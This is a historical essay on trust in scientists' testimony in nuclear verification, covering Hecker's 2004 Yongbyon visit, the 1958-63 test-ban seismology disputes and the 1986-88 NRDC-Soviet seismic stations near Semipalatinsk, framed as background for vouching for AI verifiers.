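# Trust between scientists in nuclear verification, and who could vouch for AI verifiers

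## What a scientist's word adds to nuclear verification

Nuclear verification means checking whether a government is keeping its promises about nuclear weapons, such as a promise to stop testing them or to use its reactors only for electricity. Official inspectors and remote instruments do most of this work, but several times since 1958 hostile governments have also relied on what particular scientists measured, built or saw inside each other's nuclear programmes. One was Siegfried Hecker, a metallurgist and former director of the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which developed the American atomic bomb. In January 2004, officials at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear centre let him hold a jar that they said contained plutonium metal. Two weeks later, on 21 January, he told the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee that everything he had noticed was consistent with plutonium, but that he could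 not say for certain that it was plutonium. Even if he had been certain, he said, he could not have told which batch of fuel it came from (*An Update on North Korean Nuclear Developments*, 2004).

The senators could not examine the jar, so they had to decide how far to rely on Hecker to vouch for it. Vouching here means staking one's own reputation on a claim that the listener cannot fully check. Rival states that used an AI system to check compliance with an agreement would need someone to vouch for the system.

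### What verification has to establish

Most disputes are about whether a country set off a nuclear explosion, whether it holds material for a bomb, or whether a particular plant is running.

Seismologists detect underground explosions from the ground motion they cause. They measure an explosion's size, or yield, in kilotons, each equal to the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, recounts how the two governments then argued for years over how to measure yield. The Soviet side held that distant seismometers could determine it, while the American side wanted to lower a cable into a shaft near the weapon and measure the shock wave at close range. The disagreement held up ratification until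 1990. A total ban is harder to verify, because seismologists then have to rule out very small explosions as well as large ones.

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a form of an element whose atoms have a particular weight) that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to 3 or 4 per cent for ordinary power reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, treats uranium enriched above 20 per cent as usable in a weapon. Plutonium builds up inside a reactor as the more common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons. Chemists then dissolve the spent fuel to separate out the plutonium, which is called reprocessing.

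A government can hide uranium enrichment more easily than plutonium production, as Hecker explained to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Plutonium production leaves radioactive waste, and inspectors can work out what a plant has been doing from the isotopes in that waste. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 60 grams of plutonium, but the isotopes did not fit the declaration, and outside estimates ran as high as 8.5 kilograms. Enrichment leaves much fainter traces. Hecker thought a hidden North Korean enrichment programme would be almost impossible to find without some help from the country's government.

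Analysts can sometimes tell very easily whether a plant is running, but it is harder to tell when an idle one last ran. Satellite images of steam over Yongbyon's cooling tower had already shown analysts that the reactor there was working, and Hecker's visit to the control room only confirmed it. But when Hecker walked the corridor of an idle reprocessing plant and looked into its shielded cells, he could not tell whether it had last run a week or six months earlier.

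### The usual means, and where they stop

The United States and the Soviet Union first verified their agreements by national technical means, meaning satellites, radiation sensors and seismometers that work from outside the other side's borders and don't need its permission. They relied on these alone for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere but underground and for their arms agreements of 1972, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026). They added an elaborate system of on-site inspection only with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

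The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has relied on inspection since it took effect in 1970. Every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China renounces nuclear weapons and accepts checks by the IAEA, which governments founded in 1957. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) sets out the model for these checks, which is essentially bookkeeping backed by measurement. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and declares them. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The technical conclusion is the amount of material unaccounted for in each part of a plant over a given period, with the limits of accuracy attached.

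Where IAEA inspectors can do their job, they produce measurements with error margins, and there is little need for one man's impression of a jar. But the inspectors check peaceful nuclear activities. They do not count the nuclear powers' warheads or visit their weapons laboratories. The IAEA also acknowledged in a paper for its General Conference that inspectors cannot work in any country without that country's consent.

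A state can withdraw its consent to inspections. North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002. Iran's parliament passed a law restricting inspections in June 2025, after Israeli and American strikes on the country's nuclear sites. That September, Iran International reported that inspectors had since had no access to the enrichment plants at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, objected that a national law cannot create obligations for his agency. Iranian officials nonetheless still treated the law as the only rule for the damaged sites in 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Mayhew and colleagues also note that the last arms control treaty between the largest nuclear powers had expired by April 2026 with nothing to replace it.

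Individual scientists have mattered most at test sites and weapons laboratories that no inspectorate had a right to enter, and in a country that had expelled inspectors.

### Four things a listener may trust

A senator who accepted Hecker's account was relying on Hecker's competence and honesty, whatever instrument he had used, and the access his hosts had allowed him. Any one of these could have failed without the others failing.

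Competence is the ability to recognise what one is looking at, and much of it is knowing whom to ask. Hecker was impressed that the chief engineers of the Yongbyon plants led the tour, because a director has an overview of a plant while its chief engineer knows everything that goes on in it. He could judge whether their answers about the chemistry were right, which the senators could not do. Laymen usually have to assess an expert by reputation, as Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, did when he remarked that very few people in the world knew more about plutonium than Hecker.

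An honest witness reports what he saw and doesn't go beyond it. Hecker's refusal to speculate had struck Biden more than anything else in a closed session the day before. But even an honest weapons scientist may not be free to say everything he knows, so listeners still have to ask what his employer forbids him to say. Hecker never converted North Korea's plutonium into a number of bombs, because any such figure from a Los Alamos scientist would be classified. Instead, he read out the Congressional Research Service's estimate of about seven kilograms a year, enough for one bomb. He was open about what he was leaving out and why.

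A good instrument makes the listener less dependent on both qualities, if the listener trusts it. Hecker brought no instruments to Yongbyon. His hosts' radiation detector, apparently a Geiger counter, went off near the jar, but other radioactive substances would have set it off too. He wrote in his prepared statement that a few fairly simple tests would have identified the metal, but he had no way to run them. Rival governments can also disagree about the instrument itself, as they did over the 150-kiloton limit. Each side has reason to worry about the other's equipment, because the host's detector may be rigged and the visitor's may record secret information.

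Access limits what the other three can be applied to. Hecker did not see the glove boxes where the North Koreans said they had made plutonium into metal, or the waste tanks, or the fuel factory. Inspectors with much stronger rights face the same limit. Under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme, the IAEA inspected about 30 buildings at Yongbyon. Hecker thought it did an excellent job there, but the rest of the country, which reputedly has 15,000 tunnels, was not under inspection. He contrasted South Africa, where the government helped inspectors satisfy themselves that its weapons programme was gone, with Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, where the government hid everything.

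Competence, honesty, instruments and access can to some extent make up for one another. At the Yongbyon fuel pool, Hecker pointed out that some storage canisters were still closed and got his hosts to open one that he picked at random. His competence had won him a little more access. But it could not make up for the lack of a measuring instrument when he had only a gloved hand to judge the jar, so his finding about the jar was modest. Doubts about each of the four also call for different remedies. Someone who questions a scientist's competence can ask for a second expert, and someone who questions his honesty can send a witness from the opposing camp. A laboratory can test an instrument. Only the government that controls the site can resolve doubts about access.

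### Two governments to satisfy

A visiting scientist deals with a host government, which lets him in and decides what he sees, and with his own government, which he reports to. They want different things from him, partly because only the host already knows the truth about its plant. The host needs him because the other side does not believe what it says. North Korea had publicly announced that it had reprocessed its spent fuel, and Hecker suspected that he was invited because the Americans did not believe it. His own government did not know whether the claim was true and wanted it tested.

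The host's wishes may also conflict. Kim Gye Gwan, the vice foreign minister who received the delegation, wanted to convince the Americans that his country had a nuclear deterrent. But he also told them he feared Washington would use Hecker's conclusions as a pretext to attack.

Hecker dealt with this by telling both governments the same thing. Before he left Pyongyang, he told Kim the conclusions he would report in Washington, including that he had seen nothing to show that North Korea could build a bomb. Hecker told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Kim seemed a little disappointed but asked him to repeat the conclusions at home without adding or subtracting anything. North Korea's state news agency later responded graciously, saying that if the visit had helped the United States even slightly to drop its "ambiguous view" of the country's nuclear activities, this would be a substantial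 foundation for a peaceful settlement. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *2004*, a page that accompanies Hecker's book on North Korea, quotes the statement.

The home government has reason to be wary even of this much candour. Hecker said that he hoped for a return visit and could get one only by building some trust and respect with his hosts, which gave him an interest in not offending them. His blunt verdict on the deterrent is evidence that this interest did not determine what he reported, but officials in Washington could judge that only from what he said, not from his motives.

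### Who sends the scientist, and who can disown him

Official inspectors get much of their credibility from the rules of their institution. Under the IAEA's Statute, the agency recruits above all for efficiency, technical competence and integrity, and its staff may not take instructions from any government. Inspectors who find a violation report it to the Director General, who passes it to the agency's Board of Governors, and the Board reports it to the United Nations Security Council. The host government may send escorts with the inspectors, as long as the escorts do not delay them. Under the 1972 model agreement, it may also object to a particular inspector, when the agency proposes him or at any time later, and the agency must then propose someone else. The Board considers repeated refusals. A host can therefore reject an inspector without rejecting the institution, and the rules treat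 qualified inspectors as interchangeable.

Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official interviewed for *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), pointed out that even the Director General is a member of staff, under the authority of the Board and of the member states that fund the agency.

Government laboratory scientists, by contrast, work for one side. The most useful of them know firsthand how a country makes bombs, so they are hard to fool, but both governments have reason to worry about what they might learn or let slip. Hecker needed his government's approval to go to China and North Korea, and it could refuse to approve the next trip.

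Private scientists come from universities and independent organisations. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought Soviet and American scientists together as individuals who did not speak for their governments. Gronlund credits that arrangement for the frankness of the talks and for personal relationships that later proved essential to arms control. Because no government sends these scientists, none has to disown them. They also have no right of entry anywhere and can promise nothing on a state's behalf, but they may have known people in the other country for years. John Lewis, the Stanford scholar who took Hecker to Yongbyon, had been visiting North Korea since 1987, and Hecker was sure that the North Koreans would never have let him in without the trust Lewis had built.

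Governments take advantage of the unclear line between these categories. In early January 2004 a State Department spokesman said that the Lewis delegation was not acting for the administration, which neither opposed nor facilitated the trip. Voice of America's *Delegation Visit to N. Korea is 'Private Initiative,' say US Officials* (2004) reported that another official said the travellers were in frequent contact with the administration, which would probably debrief them. The administration had blocked a congressional delegation to North Korea three months earlier, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Invites U.S. Delegation to Tour Nuclear Complex* (2004), so it chose to let this one go. Two Senate aides who went to Yongbyon with Hecker listed him among "three private citizens" in their report to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2004), although he was then a senior fellow at Los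 Alamos.

The label suited both governments. The United States could learn what Hecker saw without owing North Korea anything in return, and could have distanced itself from him if his conclusions had been awkward. North Korea could show its plutonium plant to a former director of an American nuclear weapons laboratory while insisting, as the visitors also did, that the visit was not an inspection.

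## The Geneva test-ban experts of 1958 and the dispute over inspection numbers

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed on how to police a ban on nuclear tests. Within five months the American government told the Soviet government that the system would not work as well as the scientists had thought.

The American and Soviet governments had never fully agreed on the scientists' role. Washington wanted a working system of controls before it signed a ban, while Moscow wanted the ban first. When President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts in April 1958, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter. Eisenhower replied that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for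 Monitoring a CTBT* that Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty was coming and the scientists would settle the details. The Americans meant that the scientists should find out whether a treaty was feasible.

### A network designed from one explosion

The Conference of Experts ran from 1 July to 21 August. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single team under the American physicist James Fisk. The other American delegates were Robert Bacher, who moderately favoured a test ban, and Ernest Lawrence, who opposed one and fell ill halfway through. The Western team faced delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet scientists, and a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, sat with them. The State Department sent only three fairly junior observers.

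The experts had little trouble with explosions in the air or the sea, which can be detected from their sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion may give off only seismic waves, and in 1958 the experts had data from just one such explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

The experts had only one accepted way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas in an earthquake it first moves down at some stations. But a weak first movement disappears into the background noise, so the Western scientists wanted clear readings from at least five stations. They refused to rely on existing stations run by the host government, because switching a few wires could make a downward movement look like an upward one.

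Two young American physicists calculated that about 650 stations would be needed to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British scientists, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships, which would identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The Soviets estimated that this would leave 20 events a year for inspectors to check on site, and the Americans estimated 100. Both sides recommended a system along these lines.

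The Soviet government made significant political concessions to get this report. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, lists three: sampling flights over Soviet territory with foreign observers on board, 15 to 20 control posts inside the country with at least 30 staff each, and acceptance of inspection in principle. Scoville also describes Soviet scientists changing their position in response to evidence. When they claimed that sound waves would reveal explosions at very long range, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the ranges were much shorter. The Soviet side accepted the Western draft almost unchanged.

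Many of the American delegates had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a ban it could cheat on. Scoville reports that every Western representative he discussed this with had changed his mind by the end. He noted that the Soviet scientists kept pressing for a network sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton tests, which a country planning to cheat would be unlikely to want. He predicted that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught violating it, and it did so in 1961.

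The experts left open who would order an inspection. The West wanted inspectors to visit the site of every suspicious event the network could not identify. The Soviet side wanted each case decided by a commission in which every member had a veto.

### How the agreement came apart

In October 1958, before diplomats began negotiating a treaty, the United States fired a new series of underground tests in Nevada. American seismologists compared the results with Rainier and concluded that they had overestimated Rainier's magnitude, the logarithmic measure of how strongly an event shakes the ground. They lowered it from 4.25 to 4.06. This small change mattered because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so a bomb that produces a weaker signal could be confused with many more earthquakes. The seismologists also decided that the first movement had to be three times as large as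 the background noise, rather than twice as large, as they had previously assumed.

On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate told Tsarapkin that the network would reach 90 per cent identification only at about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would probably be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, and each could be a reason to send foreign inspectors into a country. Later that month the Soviet Union presented a long list of decisions it wanted the power to veto. Jacobson and Stein suggest in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966) that the new data had given the Soviet Union another reason to guard against unwanted inspections, although it might have taken the same position anyway.

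Decoupling theory did more damage than the Nevada results. Edward Teller, a weapons physicist who opposed a test ban, had complained that the Geneva experts ignored deliberate cheating. At his suggestion, Albert Latter and other scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, worked out how a government might muffle a test. A bomb buried in solid rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb explodes in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and the waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that decoupling could weaken them by a factor of up to 300, while an American government panel put the factor at about ten. Better instruments might make up for the Nevada results, but if decoupling worked in practice, the network had to be able to catch a determined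 cheat, which the experts had not designed it to do.

Soviet officials refused for months to consider the new data. When they sent their scientists back to Geneva in November 1959, Fedorov defended the 1958 report as if it were a binding contract. According to the verbatim records cited in Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Fedorov's team objected that the Americans had used a Benioff seismograph, which did not match the 1958 specification. Fisk replied that no existing seismograph did, including the Soviet ones. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that Fisk had earlier told senior officials the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data.

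The two sides then disagreed about which measurements to count. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, a layer deep in the Earth scatters seismic waves and signals are faint. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out readings from this "shadow zone" (he put it at 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres), along with two Californian stations that had given very low values. The Americans averaged everything, and accused him of discarding data he did not like. The same explosions therefore produced two formulas for converting yield into magnitude:

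| | Magnitude (M) for a yield of Y kilotons | Magnitude of a 1-kiloton test | Stronger earthquakes per year, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| American scientists | M = 3.65 + log Y | 3.65 | 25,000 |
| Soviet scientists | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y | 4.2 | 3,000 |

The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000. The formulas differ by only about a tenth of a magnitude at 20 kilotons, but they differ more at the small yields that make a total ban hard to verify.

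At the session on decoupling, Latter presented the theory with Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a test ban. Fedorov asked why Latter, who had written with Teller against a ban, had come to Geneva at all: "To help us finish with the testing of weapons or to prevent that?" Bethe later said that the Russians seemed stunned, because the theory implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. By Barth's account, the Russians dismissed the theory as speculation. Richards and Zavales say that they eventually accepted it but saw no proof that anyone could make it work. The meeting ended without agreed conclusions on the main questions, and the American, British and Soviet delegations each attached a statement of their own views.

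### Whether it was really about science

Barth found that no Soviet scientist defended the Benioff seismograph and no American criticised it, although the Americans disagreed strongly among themselves about whether a test ban was a good idea. If the scientists had been weighing ambiguous data with no thought for their governments, at least a few should have sided with the other delegation.

They may still have been arguing in good faith. Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the Americans' instructions did not tell them to disagree. The best evidence of independence on either side is that Bethe argued for a theory that made the treaty he wanted harder to get. The most likely explanation is that the data from a handful of explosions could honestly be interpreted in several ways, and that each delegation looked hardest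 for errors in the interpretations its government could not accept.

A formula that seismologists published in 1981 for the Nevada site puts a one-kiloton test at magnitude 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the American and Soviet figures of 1959, though the comparison is rough because the two sides also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use. The Soviet optimists were closer to the truth on the larger question of whether the network would have worked. Romney had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that could be mistaken for a five-kiloton test, but by the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, the number had turned out to be approximately zero.

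But the Soviet rules for deciding which events to inspect would have failed badly. In February 1960 Tsarapkin proposed exempting any event that seismologists placed more than 60 kilometres deep. The following year the United States exploded a three-kiloton device about 350 metres down in New Mexico, and the seismic data put it at a depth of about 130 kilometres, so under the Soviet rule it would have counted as an earthquake and been exempt from inspection.

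Even with better data, each government would still have had to decide how many missed explosions it could accept. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, treats this as a political judgement that depends on what one thinks a treaty is worth and how likely the other side is to cheat.

The experts of 1958 had based their agreed numbers on a single explosion, and they had not agreed on what to do if the next one gave different numbers. The Americans regarded the numbers as provisional. The Soviet government had made concessions to get them, so to Moscow a revision looked like an attempt to demand more after the deal was made. Agreement among experts is fragile when the evidence can change, and probably more so when one side has already made concessions to reach it. The later cases help test whether scientists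 do better when they collect the evidence together.

### Three inspections or seven

In February 1960 the United States stopped asking for an inspection of every unidentified event and proposed a quota instead. American officials estimated that inspecting about 30 per cent of such events, or roughly 20 a year in the Soviet Union, would deter cheating. On 26 July the Soviet negotiators proposed a number for the first time, offering three inspections a year.

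The American figure then fell, partly because the science improved. By 1962 American researchers had cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Moscow had meanwhile withdrawn its offer and was arguing that instruments outside its borders were enough. After the Cuban missile crisis that October both governments became more flexible. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, told the Soviet side that Washington might accept eight to ten inspections, and Khrushchev offered two or three in a letter to President Kennedy. The United States eventually came down to seven, and the talks stuck there, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in March 1963. (Confusingly, the two governments were also stuck at seven and three over how many sealed automatic seismic stations to install in the Soviet Union.)

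Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. This is clearly true of the Soviet figure, which was the same in 1963 as in 1960 even though the seismology had changed greatly. The American figure moved in the same direction as the evidence, but no seismologist could have shown that seven inspections were adequate and three were not.

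One explanation for the deadlock is that Soviet officials mistook informal American remarks for an official offer of about three inspections. The remarks are usually attributed to Dean and to Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who had talked with Fedorov. Accounts differ on Dean's figure, which Richards and Zavales give as eight to ten. If they are right, someone on the Soviet side misheard him or got the lower figure elsewhere. It is unconfirmed what Wiesner told Fedorov about numbers, if anything.

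The story is still plausible. Wiesner had written in 1960 that the West was generally "ultraconservative" in the inspections it demanded, so Fedorov could reasonably have expected him to favour a lower figure. Unofficial ideas were also becoming official ones that autumn. Three American and three Soviet scientists had proposed the sealed automatic stations at a Pugwash conference in London, and the Soviet government soon took up the idea.

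A misunderstanding could explain why Khrushchev expected Washington to accept three inspections, but not where the number came from, since his negotiators had proposed it more than two years earlier. The misunderstanding was also not the only obstacle to a total ban. Richards and Zavales doubt that the US Senate would have approved one even if the two governments had agreed on a number.

Still, Wiesner and Fedorov could hardly have spoken as private scientists. Wiesner advised the president, and Fedorov had led the Soviet delegation at both Geneva meetings. Whatever Wiesner said about inspections, Fedorov had to guess whether it was Wiesner's own opinion or an offer the White House was testing. Such conversations are more useful when a scientist is well connected, but he is also easier to mistake for a spokesman.

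In July 1963 Kennedy sent a delegation to Moscow for a last attempt at a total ban. Its only seismologist, Frank Press, asked to meet his Soviet colleagues and was told that all of them were out of town or otherwise unavailable. A few days later the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and settled for a treaty that banned all other nuclear tests. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

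## American seismometers near the Soviet test site, 1986–1988

At Geneva, each delegation had brought its own data and attacked the other's, but on 9 July 1986 American and Soviet seismologists began recording ground motion together. Their station was at Karkaralinsk, about 180 kilometres from the main Soviet nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. No American government agency took part. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that often sued the US government, had arranged the station with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and paid for the American share with private donations.

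The Soviet Union was not testing at the time. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became its leader in March 1985, had suspended tests that August and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. Its officials suggested that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and could pause without losing much, and that they might be cheating anyway with small explosions in Kazakhstan. A seismic station inside the Soviet Union, recording ground motion, could help check whether they were cheating. Governments had discussed such in-country stations since 1958, but American scientists had never operated one there.

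### From Copenhagen to Karkaralinsk

Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist, was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy and advised Gorbachev. In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen, he met Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists. Von Hippel recalls in *Citizen Scientist* (2019, with Kurokawa) that Velikhov knew about the accusations of cheating and suggested that the Soviet Union might invite a credible third party to check. A passage from the published version of Velikhov's talk, which appears in von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), supports this. He proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, funded by people worried about nuclear war, and added, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," though he turned out to need a lot of permission.

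Von Hippel found three candidates: Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international group of legislators; Jack Evernden, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey; and Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC. Cochran had already come up with a similar plan. In January 1986 he drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev, asking each to let private scientists put seismometers around his country's test site. Cochran recalls in *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (2026) that a Soviet diplomat insisted the letters also call on the United States to stop testing, which killed the idea.

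All three candidates sent people to a workshop that Velikhov organised in Moscow in May 1986. The parliamentarians could not monitor the Soviet moratorium unless the United States joined it, and the Reagan administration would not let the Geological Survey participate. That left NRDC, which did not answer to any government or parliament.

On 22 May Cochran proposed three jointly staffed stations around the Soviet test site and three around the American one in Nevada. Velikhov and Adrian DeWind, the New York lawyer who chaired NRDC's board, signed an agreement on 28 May. Two of its three aims were openly political: to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, and that scientists from the two countries would work together towards one. The third was to collect data for designing a real monitoring network.

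NRDC had a month to get started. Cochran (1987) reported in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained an export licence for the equipment in just over a week. He later remembered collecting half a million dollars from each of three foundations on his return from Moscow, but the 1987 figure was recorded closer to the events. The first year cost $2.4 million in total. Neither Cochran nor NRDC had expertise in seismology, so Cochran asked Charles Archambeau, a University of Colorado seismologist who had attended the workshop, to organise the science. Archambeau persuaded Jonathan Berger and James Brune of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California to equip and send a team.

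The Americans reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment. Cochran recalls that Velikhov was in hospital and that officials told the team it could not go to the test area. To get permission, Cochran agreed in a memorandum that recording nuclear tests was "not necessary to the success" of the research. The team then set up its first instruments at Karkaralinsk, and by the end of August it had two more stations, at Bayanaul and Karasu.

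According to a story von Hippel heard from Velikhov, hardliners in the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, strongly opposed the project. Gorbachev afterwards privately suggested dropping it, and Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

The surviving resolution shows a more orderly process. On 25 June, six senior officials, including the foreign and defence ministers, had sent the leadership a memorandum about the stations, so the leadership was considering the project before the Americans arrived. On 9 July, the day the first station went up, the Communist Party's Central Committee (1986) accepted the memorandum, declared the government's support, put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and ordered coverage in *Pravda* and on television. This makes it hard to accept Cochran's recollection that Velikhov never got the permissions he needed. Velikhov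 may well have said something like the famous line, and he took a risk by bringing the Americans to Moscow before his government had finished deciding, but he did not present it with a project it had never approved.

### What a nearby station can record

Stations outside the Soviet Union could already detect very small tests there. In July 1985 an array of seismometers in Norway recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away, and the signal was about 30 times as strong as the background noise. As the team was setting up, Cochran freely admitted to the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he thought existing stations outside the country were good enough to detect low-yield explosions.

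A nearby station is better than a distant one for identifying what caused a signal. Seismic waves mix fast and slow vibrations, and rock generally absorbs the fast ones sooner, so a distant station may not record them. The fast vibrations help distinguish small explosions from large earthquakes because the explosions produce relatively more of them. On 14 September 1979, for example, the Norwegian array recorded a distant earthquake whose signal completely hid that of a half-kiloton Soviet test about a minute later. When seismologists kept only vibrations above about three per second, the earthquake faded and the explosion stood out. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev this pair of recordings at a meeting in Moscow in July 1986.

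High frequencies matter even more for decoupling, the trick of muffling a bomb in a large cavity that had so disturbed the Geneva talks. The constants in the formulas that convert yield into magnitude, such as the two from 1959, depend on the rock and on how the bomb is buried. A published estimate for explosions in salt, where large cavities are easiest to make, gives these values:

| One-kiloton explosion in salt | Magnitude |
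|---|---|
| Fully coupled (packed tightly in the rock) | 4.46 |
| Decoupled (in a large cavity) | 2.61 |
| Difference | 1.85 |

Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold change in the size of the signal, so a difference of 1.85 makes the signal about 70 times smaller (10^1.85). If the signal is roughly proportional to the yield, the muffled bomb looks like an unmuffled explosion of about 14 tons. Seismologists would then have to distinguish it from mining and quarry blasts and small earthquakes.

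The factor of 70 applies to slow vibrations. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, decoupling probably weakens fast ones by a factor of only 7 to 10, which lowers the magnitude by 0.85 to 1 instead of 1.85. Muffling a test would therefore hide much less of it from a station close enough to record the fast vibrations.

In May 1986 Archambeau, Evernden and a third seismologist argued that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a one-kiloton limit even if tests were fully decoupled. Their calculation assumed that the Soviet Union had very quiet sites and that vibrations of 30 to 40 cycles per second travelled well through its old, stable rock. American scientists had little data from inside the country to check either assumption.

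### What the stations found

The project put its stations on granite hills, and Soviet crews drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep to shield the best seismometers from wind and other surface noise. NRDC expected these instruments to detect explosions of a few tons on the test site. Until they were ready, the team used portable equipment at the surface.

On 21 July 1986 the Karkaralinsk station recorded a magnitude 4.6 earthquake 626 kilometres away. Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987), in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, reported a clear signal at frequencies up to at least 30 vibrations per second, the limit set by a filter in the recording equipment. In April 1987 Cochran said that preliminary analysis supported both assumptions behind the 40-station network.

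The best test came in the first week of September 1987, when fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three chemical explosions near the test site (Cochran 1989, *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences...*). Two used 10 tons of explosive and one used 20. They were meant to produce about the same seismic signal as a decoupled one-kiloton bomb, and the 14-ton figure above explains the choice of sizes.

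All three stations recorded strong signals, including at high frequencies. By luck, waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand arrived less than a minute before those from one of the 10-ton explosions, and the seismologists could easily tell the two apart. Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987) quotes Cochran calling the experiment "successful beyond our wildest dreams". Archambeau concluded that stations could detect a decoupled one-kiloton test at the Soviet site from well beyond 1,000 kilometres, over an area of more than 3 million square kilometres.

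Small explosions near the test site produced clear high-frequency signals at stations some 100 to 250 kilometres away. Archambeau had to extrapolate these results to 1,000 kilometres, and the Soviet Union is a very large and geologically varied country. The Office of Technology Assessment, which printed one of the recordings in its 1988 report, found that seismologists generally thought high frequencies useful but disagreed on how much they would improve monitoring. It thought only more data from across the country would settle this. Detecting a signal is also easier than proving what caused it, and one well-timed earthquake could not show how well seismologists would tell nuclear tests from thousands of small earthquakes and quarry blasts.

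The stations also helped with an older dispute over whether the Soviet Union had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The Reagan administration said it probably had. Seismologists had worked out the relation between magnitude and yield mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. The rock under the Kazakhstan site is colder and transmits waves better, so an explosion there looks bigger than the same explosion in Nevada. With the slope of ⅔ in the Soviet formula of 1959, an uncorrected difference of only 0.2 in magnitude doubles the estimated yield, so a legal 150-kiloton test would look like 300 kilotons.

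The Kazakhstan stations could help measure the correction by recording American tests. A seismic wave loses the same share of its strength in either direction between Nevada and Kazakhstan. The American government knew the yields of its own tests, so it could work out how much of the signal was lost on the way and correct its estimates of Soviet yields accordingly. Physics Today reported that the recordings gave scientists the first unclassified data on these losses.

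### Restrictions in both countries

Gorbachev ended the moratorium in February 1987, and the Soviet government insisted that the stations shut down during each of its tests. A few days before each test, a military official flew to each station, where the staff switched off the instruments and sealed them. An official returned the day after the test so that the staff could restart them. At first, the American team had trouble getting to all three stations to switch them back on. Cochran estimated that the stations were out of operation about half the time between 26 February and his talk in late April.

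Soviet officials said the project was meant to verify a ban, not to measure the yields of tests. Cochran accepted this, although a station that its host can switch off is less useful for verification. He argued that the project was meant to show that stations could detect secret tests, which did not require recording announced ones. The shutdowns also had a benefit, because the Soviet government, which had not previously announced its tests, now had to give NRDC formal notice of each one.

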